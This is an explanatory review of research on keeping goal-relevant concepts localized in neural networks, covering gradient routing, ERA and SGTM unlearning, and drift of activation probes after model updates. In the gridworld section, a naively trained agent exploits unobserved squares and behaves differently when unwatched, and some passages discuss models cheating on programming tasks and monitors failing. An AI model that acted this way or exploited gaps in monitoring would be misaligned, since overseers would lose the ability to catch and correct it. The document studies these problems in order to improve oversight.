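# Training designs that keep goal-relevant concepts localized and stable

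## Why concepts spread and move during training, and how both are measured

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers choose the training data and the score to improve, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers. Nobody chooses where in the network each thing it learns is stored. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Several research groups have tried to confine what a network learns about a subject to known parts of the network (localization) and to keep it there, with the same meaning, as training continues (stability).

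Suppose an auditor is checking a language model that sometimes cheats on programming tasks. The auditor finds a consistent difference between the numbers inside the network when it cheats and when it doesn't, and builds a detector from that difference. After the developer trains the model for another month, the detector no longer flags any cheating. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may now represent cheating in a way the detector misses, and the auditor can't tell which from the readings alone. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested detectors of this kind on several openly available models. Further training often made them unreliable, while storing a model's numbers at lower precision mostly left them working.

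The auditor wanted to find a goal-relevant concept, meaning an internal representation that affects which outcomes a model pursues or avoids. Examples include whether to cheat and whether to refuse a request. Knowledge of virology is not a goal-relevant concept, although a model could use it for many different ends. A method that confines knowledge to one place may therefore fail to confine a goal. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) give a small example of confining goals. They trained a game-playing network to reach two kinds of square, diamonds and ghosts, and had separate modules learn the two behaviors. Switching off the ghost module steered the network toward diamonds.

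If engineers know where a network represents a concept, they can monitor it there and strengthen, weaken or delete it. If the location also lasts, they don't have to repeat the search after each round of training. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda that builds on gradient routing, argues that confining a task to one region also helps interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, because researchers who want to understand that task have much less to search.

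### The parts of a network

A network's adjustable numbers are its weights. The network combines each input with the weights to produce further numbers, called activations, which are specific to that input. A loss function compares the final output with the desired one and returns a single number, which is lower when the output is better. The gradient for each weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight alone increases slightly. Training computes the gradients from the output backward, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on new batches of data. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on less and narrower data. It can leave the original weights unchanged and train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the network.

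Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which handles each token separately and whose internal units are called neurons. Each block adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. The running total is called the residual stream, and every later layer reads from it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a single MLP neuron as adding one fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel MLPs in a layer, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

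A vector of $d$ numbers is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and much of interpretability treats a concept as a direction in that space: the more of the concept there is in the input, the further the activation lies along the direction. A linear probe looks for such a direction. It computes

$$z(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is the activation vector and $w$ and $b$ come from fitting the probe to labeled examples. A positive $z$ counts as a detection. A successful probe shows that the information is readable, which is weaker than showing that the network uses it. For that, researchers turn to ablation: they delete part of the network, or set it to zero or to its average value, and see what changes in the output.

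### Why nothing holds a concept in place

The loss depends only on outputs, and many arrangements of weights give the same outputs. Swapping two neurons in an MLP, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged. Similarly, if one layer passes on a rotated version $Rh$ of its activations and the next layer's weights change from $W$ to $WR^{-1}$, the next layer still computes $WR^{-1}Rh = Wh$. Because the loss is the same for all these arrangements, nothing in ordinary training ties a concept to particular neurons or directions.

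A network with two weights shows how learning spreads. Its output is $a + b$, both weights start at 0, the target is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b-1)^2$. The gradient is $a+b-1$ for both weights, so they rise together and stop at 0.5 each. Deleting $b$ then removes only half of what the network learned. If a mask instead multiplies the gradient of $b$ by zero from the start, $a$ rises to 1 alone, and deleting $a$ removes everything. If the mask is then removed and the target is raised to 2, both weights gain 0.5, ending at 1.5 and 0.5. A quarter of the output now comes from $b$, which the mask had kept at 0. Real networks are far more complex, but localization produced by a constraint may also fade in them once the constraint stops.

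Crowding is another source of spread. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean". Superposition is the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. In a plane, only two directions can be perpendicular. Three evenly spaced features sit at 120 degrees to one another, so a reading of one picks up $-0.5$ times each of the others. In thousands of dimensions, many more directions fit at nearly right angles, and the interference is mild as long as few features are active at once. In the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2023, Anthropic researchers suggested superposition as one possible cause of neurons that respond to unrelated things. One neuron in their small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. There are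 other possible causes, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists some. For instance, features may have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes toy models in which the most common and important features had their own dimensions while rarer ones shared. If large models do the same, an auditor would have trouble deleting a concept like "here is a chance to cheat" cleanly, because it is presumably rare, and deleting a concept that shares dimensions would also damage the others that use them.

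In the autumn of 2026, researchers began actively disputing how far real language models work this way. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, Cammarata included, had misread the classic evidence. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features that researchers extract with a separate trained model. Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer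 MLP neurons* and expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token, holding the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer, but making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. So individual neurons may well be legible, but a concept can still be spread over so many of them that no one part can be cut out to remove it.

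Concepts also move after a model has learned them. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) fitted probes to small models, then kept training the models. Within 1,500 steps, the probes' accuracy was close to chance. The information was intact, since a linear map plus an offset, fitted to pairs of old and new activations without any labels, restored the probes in all nine cases. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the drift, so the space had changed shape as well as rotated. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that the representations of names left out of the fine-tuning data shifted by about 11% on average, on a measure explained in the last part of this section. With self-distillation, which uses the model's own earlier outputs as a training target, the shift settled near 5%.

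Sometimes a neuron comes to represent a different concept during training. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". There is also some evidence of stability. In a case study of fine-tuned models, Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had acquired in the original training. At present, it seems necessary to measure how much a given concept moves.

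### Ways to control location

An alternative to preventing this movement is to explain the whole network and find each concept again after every update, but this has proved difficult. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to fully understand networks by breaking them into interpretable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The work has become more urgent partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their text catches less. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One reason full explanation is slow may be that researchers still disagree about what the components are, as in the argument about neurons.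 Cloud and colleagues think full explanation is also unnecessary. They argue that controlling the mechanisms behind a limited set of safety-critical properties might be enough for significant guarantees.

Proposals for such control fall into three families. The first controls which weights training updates. One example is gradient routing, which masks the gradients according to the data so that chosen examples update only chosen parts of the network. The mask doesn't change how the network computes its outputs. The two-weight example above used such a mask.

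A second family of designs constrains the architecture. A designer can give a subject its own removable module, or force most weights to be zero so that the few remaining connections are easier to trace. Cloud and colleagues cite an early example from 2021, in which Gururangan and others gave each domain of text its own expert module. Disabling an expert left a model close to one that had never trained on that expert's domain.

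The third family penalizes movement by adding a term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda D$$

Here $D$ measures how far a representation has moved from a chosen direction, or from its value in an earlier checkpoint, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. A term like this is an anchoring penalty. A higher $\lambda$ keeps the concept more stable and leaves the network less freedom to fit the task.

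Actual designs often combine these approaches. A removable module, for example, still needs a rule for what it learns, and an obvious rule can put knowledge in the wrong place. *Selective modularity* considers a module meant to hold harmful knowledge, with a gate that can shut it off. If the gate is shut while the model trains on harmful text, the rest of the network learns that text instead.

Designs also differ in how much they try to cover. Targeted designs deal with a few concepts chosen in advance. Untargeted designs try to make everything in the network easier to locate, and the clearest example is training with almost all weights at zero. *Selective modularity* expects targeted methods to perform better in general, because untargeted ones sacrifice some performance for generality. That seems right when the concept is known and someone can label examples of it, but a targeted design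 provides no way to locate or control a goal that nobody thought to name. How much a targeted design covers also depends on absorption, the hypothesized tendency of a region trained on labeled examples to take up learning from related unlabeled ones, and on entanglement, where two capabilities share so much computation that removing one harms the other.

### What "survives continued training" can mean

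Researchers use phrases like this for at least three different findings, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

Researchers most often ask whether a deleted capability comes back. In a relearning test, they fine-tune the model on the removed material and count the steps until its loss on that material reaches a reference level. They need to compare this count with that of a similar model that never saw the material, since any capable model can learn virology from virology texts. If that model takes 500 steps and the edited one takes 20, the edit mostly hid the knowledge. Methods applied after ordinary training tend to do badly on this test. Cloud and colleagues cite work in which a tiny number of examples restored abilities that such methods had suppressed, and other work in which models relearned a concept very quickly after researchers had cut out the parts that seemed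 to hold it. They suggest this happens because the exact parts are very hard to find after training. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide it.

Probes can help show what is left behind. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the fast suppression of a behavior from the slow drift of the underlying representation. In one of its tests, a probe is used to detect traces of deleted rules at the input and after every layer. The test takes the best result, so an intact remnant at any depth should show up.

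A relearning test cannot answer the second question, which is whether a concept that nobody deleted stays put once the mask or penalty stops. For that, one can ablate the same region at a series of checkpoints and track the damage:

$$E(t) = L_{\text{ablated}}(t) - L_{\text{intact}}(t)$$

with both losses measured on data that involve the concept. If $E$ shrinks while the intact model does as well as ever, the concept has moved, or a second copy has grown elsewhere. In the two-weight network, deleting $a$ removed all of the output at first, and only three quarters of it after the unmasked training. The damage to unrelated data needs watching as well. If that grows, the region has taken on other work, and deleting it no longer removes just the one concept.

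The third question is whether a direction keeps its meaning. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the old direction and the new one:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

If a concept's direction is $(3, 4)$ at one checkpoint and a fresh probe finds $(4, 3)$ at the next, both vectors have length 5 and their cosine is $(12 + 12)/25 = 0.96$, an angle of about 16 degrees. If later training moves the direction to $(5, 0)$, its cosine with the original falls to $15/25 = 0.6$, or about 53 degrees, and a probe still pointing along $(3, 4)$ picks up only 60% of the concept's signal. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine, so the 11% shift after fine-tuning corresponds to an average cosine of 0.89, or roughly 27 degrees for a single pair of vectors. In large models, even a cosine of 0.6 is very unlikely to arise by chance, because two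 random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

Fitting a fresh probe to the changed model directly tests whether a concept can still be read from it, which the angle doesn't settle. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models against probes for a property, a harsher test than ordinary fine-tuning. Fresh probes detected the property afterward about as well as probes fitted to the original models had. For ordinary model releases, Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, mention a finding by Tsatsos that the angle between two models' safety directions is a poor guide to whether an old probe still works.

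After a model update, a probe can still rank prompts correctly while its old threshold flags many more harmless ones. Shire and Kim kept probes for harmful prompts fixed, along with thresholds chosen to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and replaced the underlying models with updated public versions. The probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before, but in the worst case the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. An update that adds the same amount to every score would have this effect, because it keeps the prompts in the same order but pushes more harmless ones over the threshold.

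## Gradient routing in small language models and a gridworld

Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in late 2024 and tested it on images of digits, children's stories, web text and a simple game. Their supervisor, Alex Turner, explained in a short talk that penalizing a model for an unwanted ability can leave the ability in place and teach the model not to show it. The team therefore allows the learning but tries to "control where it happens."

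### How the mask works

If a quantity $v$ inside the network (a neuron's activation, say) feeds directly into several later quantities $u$, then the effect of $v$ on the loss is the sum of its effects through each $u$. Gradient routing multiplies every term of that sum by a factor $\alpha$, which can differ from one training example to the next:

$$g_i(v) = \sum_{u} \alpha_i(v,u)\; g_i(u)\; \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

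Here $g_i(v)$ is the masked gradient of the loss with respect to $v$ on the $i$-th example. The calculation starts at the loss, where $g_i$ is 1, and works backward. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. An $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the gradient along its connection, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses it, so that training on the example makes the weights behind that connection worse at predicting the example.

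In practice, the team masked only the outputs of a few layers, which takes one line of code:

$$x = m \odot a + (1-m) \odot \text{detach}(a)$$

The vector $a$ holds a layer's activations, $m$ is the mask, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The detach operation returns the same numbers but stops gradients from flowing back through them.

Suppose an input of 1 reaches two neurons whose incoming weights are 2 and 3, and the next layer adds their activations. With the mask $(1, 0)$, the first neuron passes on $1 \times 2 + 0 \times 2 = 2$ and the second passes on $0 \times 3 + 1 \times 3 = 3$. The output is 5, the same as without a mask. If the target is 6 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient at the output is $-1$. This gradient reaches only the first neuron's weight, and a step of size 0.1 raises that weight to 2.1. The second neuron's weight stays at 3, even though that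 neuron contributed to the output, so the same input now gives 5.1.

With a mask on activations, weights in later layers that take input from the second neuron still update, and earlier layers update as if that neuron had no influence on the output. To avoid these side effects, *Selective modularity* recommends masking the parameters' own gradients, which lets the rest of the network learn normally. A later experiment on Wikipedia text does this. The masking adds almost no computation.

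### Digits and place names

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from it. Cloud's team trained one to turn images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, routing the digits 0–4 to one half of the code and 5–9 to the other. They then trained an extra decoder on each half without letting it influence the code. The decoder trained on the 5–9 half reconstructed those digits with an average pixel error of 0.08. Its error on 0–4 was 0.32, and it produced nearly the same blur for each of those digits.

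The split also needed a penalty on the size of the numbers in the code, which discourages the network from storing anything it can do without. When an ordinary autoencoder trained only on 5–9, a decoder could recover 0–4 from its code equally well, so leaving data out doesn't separate the digits by itself. This is a simple case of entanglement: a 3 looks much like part of an 8, so the features that encode one help with the other. The penalty probably accounts for much of the separation, because adding it to the autoencoder that saw only 5–9 gave errors of 0.27 and 0.11, most of the way to a clean split. Routing made it possible to keep both halves in a single network that handles all ten digits.

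A follow-up experiment on photographs of 100 kinds of objects also produced a split, but the network classified the photographs significantly less accurately. Brief checks suggested that the routing, rather than the penalty, caused the drop in accuracy.

Cloud and colleagues tried to give a concept a single known direction in a language model. They trained a 303-million-parameter transformer on educational web text. Wherever the next token was " California", they blocked the gradients to every dimension of the residual stream except the first, in layers 6 to 18. After training, they ranked the model's vocabulary by how closely each token's output vector lined up with that dimension. " California" ranked first, and Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento were all in the top ten, though the team had restricted gradients only for " California".

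Adding a fixed amount to this one number while the model writes steers it toward California. Four of the five steered samples in the paper mention California, and the other is about the vagus nerve. The list of related words is weaker evidence than it looks, because words for American states have similar vectors in any language model, so pulling one onto an axis would tend to move the others partway there. The experiment also didn't test whether the model had a second representation of California elsewhere.

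### Deleting trees and viruses

To remove a subject, the team used a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA). They added new neurons to some of the MLPs and trained the whole model from scratch. During training, they routed the forget data (the material to remove) to the new neurons and let the retain data (the material to keep) update the whole network. They then deleted the new neurons.

The first test used a 28-million-parameter model and 400,000 simple children's stories. A story counted as forget data if it contained a word such as "tree", "forest" or "woodland", and 20% of the stories did. The routing depended on the token. For "tree", the gradient to the original neurons was multiplied by $-0.75$, which pushed them away from predicting the word while 64 new neurons in each of the first five layers learned it. For "bird", which was about four times as frequent in forget stories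 as in the others, the multiplier works out to roughly 0.27. Gradients from common words like "the" updated all parameters as usual.

The team compared ERA with three alternatives:

- Data filtering trains a fresh model without the labeled forget stories.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) takes a finished model and fine-tunes it to scramble its activations on forget data.
- DEMix, the 2021 design by Gururangan and others, has one set of experts for forget data and another for retain data. Here, the team deleted the forget experts after training.

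To imitate imperfect labeling, the researchers left some forget stories unlabeled, and each method treated those as stories to keep. Whenever labels were incomplete, ERA raised the loss on forget stories more than any other method, both before and after the models were retrained on 64 forget stories. It beat even filtering, because a filtered model still learns about trees from the unlabeled stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust to retraining, which undid most of RMU's effect. ERA was about as robust as RMU after the researchers corrected for the general damage that ERA does.

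That damage was considerable, and it grew with the amount of data routed. Adding and deleting neurons in the same way but without routing had almost no effect, so the routing accounts for both the forgetting and the harm. Even after a short repair on retain stories, one ERA model continued a story about a kind girl named Lily with "she saw a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty".

A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The team chose 20 tokens related to virology, including " virus", "RNA" and " vaccine", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.687 on virology papers and by 1.939 on general web text, so the deletion initially did more harm to performance on general text, which the team wanted to preserve. They repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text, then retrained it for 20 steps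 on two virology documents. The loss remained 0.182 higher than before deletion on virology papers and 0.032 higher on general text. The model therefore typically gave the correct next token about 17% less probability in virology papers and 3% less in general text.

A reader commenting on the announcement by Cloud and colleagues pointed out that the two kinds of retraining were unequal, because the general text was varied while the virology retraining repeated the same two documents. The team accepted the criticism and retrained the model 12 times on different samples of its original data mix. The model almost recovered on general text, but its loss on virology stayed about 0.1 above its starting point. This is better evidence of localization, though the amount is modest. The test doesn't show how close ERA came to complete removal, because the team didn't include a comparison model that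 had never seen the virology papers.

### Absorption, and why separate experts miss it

In both language experiments, the deletion also affected material that the labels didn't cover. With the 20 chosen tokens left out of the virology measurement, the loss still rose by 0.171, almost as much as with them included. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption. In their account, labeled examples first build useful features in the chosen region. Because the mask doesn't affect the forward pass, those features also help predict related unlabeled examples. This reduces the prediction error on those examples, and therefore their gradients, so the rest of the network learns less of the same material.

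A network whose output is the sum of two weights, $a + b$, can illustrate this. The target is 1, both weights start at 0, and $a$ is the part to delete later. Labeled examples update only $a$, and unlabeled ones update both weights. If half the examples are labeled, $a$ moves twice as fast as $b$, so $a$ ends at about 2/3 and $b$ at about 1/3. With no labels, each would end at 1/2. If the labeled examples all come first, $a$ reaches 1, the error disappears, and $b$ never moves, however many unlabeled examples follow.

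If the unlabeled examples instead pass through $b$ alone, as they do in DEMix, the output on them is just $b$, whatever $a$ has learned. The error therefore starts at full size, and $b$ rises to 1. Deleting $a$ then leaves $b$ unchanged. Something similar happened with the stories. Unless every forget story had a label, deleting the forget experts lowered the loss on forget stories, because the retain experts had trained on the unlabeled forget stories as well as on a much larger set of other stories.

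The toy network also suggests that shared error can't fully explain localization when labels are scarce. With labels on a random 10% of examples, $b$ would still end at about 0.47, only slightly less than with no labels. Strong localization from so few labels seems to need feedback in which the region that is slightly ahead on a subject learns it faster. The original paper mentions this possibility, and *Selective modularity* lists it as an open question, along with whether the same features get absorbed in every training run. None of these experiments showed absorption directly. The later work on Wikipedia text comes closer by measuring the size of the gradients in each part of the network.

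### Two goals in a gridworld

The team tried to localize something like a goal only in the gridworld experiment. An agent, a diamond and a ghost start at random positions on a 5-by-5 grid. The agent moves one square per step, and the episode ends when it reaches either object or after 32 steps. The aim is to train an agent that goes to the diamond and not to the ghost.

The trainer often can't tell whether the agent reached the diamond or the ghost. At the start of each episode, each of them is independently under oversight with probability $p$. If the agent ends on a square under oversight, the trainer learns which one it reached. Otherwise, the trainer learns only that it reached one of them. The agent sees the whole grid, including which squares are under oversight, so it can behave well when the trainer can check and differently otherwise.

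No reward function can specify the wanted behavior in this setting, because a reward can depend only on what the trainer observes. Suppose neither square is under oversight, the ghost is two steps away and the diamond is five. Reaching either one looks the same to the trainer, so the reward $r$ must be the same for both. Rewards lose 3% of their value with each step, which makes the ghost worth about $0.94r$ and the diamond about $0.86r$. If $r$ is positive, the agent does better by going to the ghost. If $r$ is zero, the agent has no reason to go to either square, and if it is negative, the best policy is to avoid both. This is true whatever rewards the trainer sets for observed squares.

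Cloud and colleagues trained two ordinary agents for comparison. The first, trained with what they call naive training, learned from all episodes. It received $-1$ for reaching an observed ghost and $+1$ for reaching anything else. Their announcement reports that it learned to go to the ghost every time the ghost was closer and not under oversight. The second agent learned only from episodes whose outcome the trainer knew. At oversight levels below 40%, it never learned to take the shortest path to the diamond, however long it trained. This kind of filtering doesn't leave a fair sample of episodes, because which ones remain depends on the oversight flags and on where the agent chose to go.

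For gradient routing, the team gave the network two experts and a gate. In a state $s$, the gate outputs a number $\Gamma(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the network combines the experts' outputs as

$$\text{MoE}(s) = \Gamma(s)\,E_{\text{diamond}}(s) + (1-\Gamma(s))\,E_{\text{ghost}}(s)$$

before a final layer turns the result into probabilities for the four moves. The reward treats the two squares alike, so the agent learns to reach both. When an episode ends at an observed ghost, a mask blocks the update to the diamond expert, and a separate loss term trains the gate to favor the ghost expert in the states that led there. An observed diamond has the opposite effect. After an unobserved ending, the whole network updates normally. Once training is over, the team fixes the gate at 1, which removes the ghost expert.

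The resulting agent outperformed both ordinary agents when oversight was scarce. It still did reasonably well at 1% oversight, and at 5% it matched the others' performance at 30%. Steering also worked in states where neither square was under oversight. The labels only determined which expert learned from an episode. They never entered the reward, so the agent had nothing to gain from behaving differently when the trainer could check.

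The gate helps to explain how so few labels could be enough. Each expert's share of the gradient is proportional to its gate weight. If the gate has learned to favor the ghost expert when the agent is heading for a ghost, that expert also receives most of the gradient from unobserved visits to ghosts. In separate tests, neither the gate nor routing was sufficient alone. The gate without routing didn't reliably produce specialized experts. With routing but the gate fixed at one half, the experts began to specialize early in training, but on average this faded.

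The separation faded even though the masks were still confining every labeled episode to its own expert, presumably because the far more numerous unlabeled episodes were updating both experts equally. This suggests that masking a small share of the data may not be enough by itself to keep a concept localized. Cloud and colleagues didn't continue training the successful agent without the masks, so it isn't known how long its two experts would have stayed separate.

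Gates make it less disruptive to remove a module later, because the network already runs with the module almost closed during part of its training. But if a gate closes the module on the data it should absorb, the rest of the network learns from those data instead, as in DEMix. *Selective modularity* describes this as a trade-off to manage. It reports that, in language models, occasionally training with the removable part switched off during pretraining also reduced the damage from the final deletion. These deployment-configuration updates carry the same risk when labels are incomplete, since the part that will remain learns from any unlabeled harmful text in them.

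*Interpreting Gradient Routing's Scalable Oversight* independently reruns the game and weakens the case that routing was necessary for the good scores. In the rerun, naive training performed well for a while and then got worse as the agent learned to exploit unobserved squares, while the routed agent's score dipped early on and then rose. To catch naive training before it declined, the rerun held back some of the labeled episodes, measured performance on them during training, and kept the best checkpoint. With this change, naive training did about as well as gradient routing at most oversight levels, and slightly worse at 1%. Choosing a checkpoint this way requires held-back episodes that are typical of the situations the agent will face, which would be hard to guarantee outside a toy problem. The resulting agent also has no ghost expert to delete, and further training would make it worse.

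The gridworld is better evidence that two goals can occupy separate modules than that separating them is the best way to get a good agent.

### What remains after a goal is deleted

The steered agent almost never headed for a ghost, but it consistently walked onto one that lay on the shortest path to the diamond. Deleting the ghost expert had removed the attraction to ghosts without creating any tendency to avoid them. The team also trained a comparison agent on a random sample of episodes whose outcomes were all visible, which the problem setup doesn't allow. At 10% oversight, this agent needed three to four times as many training steps to match the steered agent, but eventually scored about 0.2 higher, on a scale where a diamond is worth 1 and a ghost $-1$.

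The deletion may have removed the ability to find a ghost as well as the inclination, because each expert in the game received the full grid and had its own layers, so the ghost expert may have held both. In an appendix, Cloud and colleagues call the first a capability, the processing that a behavior requires, and the second a disposition, the processing that determines whether the behavior happens. They describe these definitions as informal. For example, locating a red square and working out the shortest path to it would be a capability, while choosing that path over the path to a blue square would be a disposition.

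They expect capabilities and dispositions to cause trouble at different stages. Capabilities are hard to separate during training because they often overlap. For example, a security researcher and a criminal hacker need many of the same skills. If the separation succeeds, though, developers can safely keep training what is left, because the deleted skill is no longer available to it. Dispositions might be easier to separate, since two inclinations can share the same skills. But after deletion, the remaining module has to control behavior in situations that the deleted one used to handle, and it may not do so sensibly. More training is the obvious fix, but it could bring the unwanted disposition back. If this is right, further training is most dangerous for the goals that developers would most like to delete.

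*Selective modularity* proposes a more general version of the game. The true reward would be a sum of terms, such as helpfulness and honesty, and trainers would observe each term only some of the time. Each term would update its own region of the network, so that developers could later adjust the corresponding motivation. It also suggests letting a language model learn to cheat, confining what it learns about cheating to a known region of its network, and then deleting that region. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since put this into practice.

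Labeling dishonesty is another obstacle. The language experiments chose what to route by looking at single tokens, but no single token marks a passage as dishonest. Whether a sentence is honest depends partly on what the model that wrote it represents as true. A classifier or probe could supply the labels, but a dishonest passage also contains grammar, facts and reasoning that the whole network should learn. The agenda leaves open whether routing such passages would isolate only the dishonesty or the rest of their content too.

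### Doubts about the cost

According to the announcement by Cloud and colleagues, the most likely reason for the whole approach to fail is its alignment tax, the performance or money sacrificed to use a safety method. Part of this tax comes from entanglement and would apply to some separations whatever method developers used. Another part comes from tuning, because developers have to choose which tokens to route, how many neurons to give them, how strongly to reverse the gradients elsewhere and how large a penalty to add. The results were sensitive to these choices, and repeating the search on a large model might cost too much.

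In the discussion below the post, one reader thought that absorption was probably crucial but doubted that methods like this could ever bring the performance penalty below a factor of ten. Another said that modular training had been around for years without catching on because networks that share their parameters freely tend to perform better. Replying to other questions, members of Cloud's team agreed that the method had hurt the story model a lot and said that masking parameters instead of activations performed much better. One team member estimated a chance of about 40% that a small configuration change would make localization much more stable and reduce the penalty, but added that some colleagues were less optimistic. Without such an improvement, this member saw no point in trying larger models.

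The team tried several ways of applying ERA's masks only while fine-tuning a finished model, which would avoid the expense of pretraining a new one, but none of them worked. They attribute this to the model having already settled on its own ways of representing things. Developers using ERA would therefore have to decide what to isolate before they begin pretraining.

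## Removing biology from a Wikipedia-trained model by masking gradients

Members of Cloud's team had reported that masking parameters performed much better than masking activations. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) develops parameter masking into a method called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The researchers wanted to know whether SGTM could remove a subject more thoroughly than data filtering when some labels are wrong, and what drawbacks it would have.

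### Which weights learn from which examples

SGTM reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the subject the developers want to remove. The weights of these units are the forget parameters, and all other weights are the retain parameters. Training examples confidently labeled as the unwanted subject are forget examples, those confidently labeled as something else are retain examples, and the rest are treated as unlabeled.

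| Training example | How the network makes its prediction | Weights that update |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | As usual | Forget parameters only |
| Retain | With the forget parameters at zero | Retain parameters only |
| Unlabeled | As usual | All |

On a forget example, the training code computes every gradient normally, then sets those of the retain parameters to zero. On a retain example, it switches off the forget parameters before the network makes its prediction, so the other weights learn to work without them, as they will have to at deployment. SGTM makes this second kind of update only on confidently labeled examples, which helps keep the unwanted subject out of the remaining network. After training, the developers permanently set the forget parameters to zero.

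A small example shows what changes when the mask moves from activations to parameters. Suppose a forget weight $f = 1$ in an early layer puts the number $x = f$ into the residual stream. In a later layer, a retain neuron reads $x$ through an incoming weight $r = 2$ and writes back through an outgoing weight $w = 3$. If the neuron simply multiplies, the output is

$$y = x + w r x = 1 + 6 = 7$$

With a target of 8 and a loss of half the squared error, the gradient at the output is $-1$. The true gradients of the three weights are then $-7$ for $f$, $-3$ for $r$ and $-2$ for $w$.

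A mask on the neuron's activation stops the gradient at that point. The incoming weight $r$ gets a gradient of zero, as intended. The outgoing weight $w$ still gets $-2$, because its gradient depends only on the activation's value and the gradient at the output, so a forget example changes a retain weight. The weight $f$ gets $-1$ instead of $-7$, so it updates as if the neuron had no effect, although the neuron supplies six sevenths of the output. Masking the parameters' gradients instead sets those of $r$ and $w$ to zero and leaves $f$ with its true gradient of $-7$.

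### Removing Spanish from children's stories

Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on 1.2 billion tokens of simple children's stories in English and in Spanish translation. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. Because they knew the language of every story, they could simulate a poor classifier by moving a chosen share of the Spanish stories into the unlabeled group. For comparison, they trained models on the same data with only the labeled Spanish stories filtered out.

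Deleting part of a network can make Spanish words far too improbable, which raises the loss on Spanish even if the model retains what it learned about the language. To correct for this, the team fitted one adjustment for each word or word piece in the vocabulary before comparing losses.

A filter that catches every Spanish story is ideal because the model then learns no Spanish. But when the filter missed even a few stories, the loss on Spanish dropped quickly. With SGTM it fell much more slowly, and at every error rate above zero SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did. SGTM also beat the original form of gradient routing on both languages at every rate. However, the SGTM model was worse at English than the filtered model. With 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, SGTM came close to the perfect filter on Spanish, but its English was only about as good as the filtered model's was 80% of the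 way through training.

The team also varied how often the classifier mislabeled English stories as Spanish. SGTM's advantage in forgetting was largest when the classifier identified 40% to 80% of the Spanish, and its disadvantage in English shrank as the classifier got worse.

### How much unlabeled Spanish leaked through

To measure how much Spanish the retain parameters had learned from the unlabeled stories, the team trained a series of ordinary models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This produced a curve relating the number of Spanish tokens to the loss on Spanish. They could then find any SGTM model's post-deletion loss on the curve and read off how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss.

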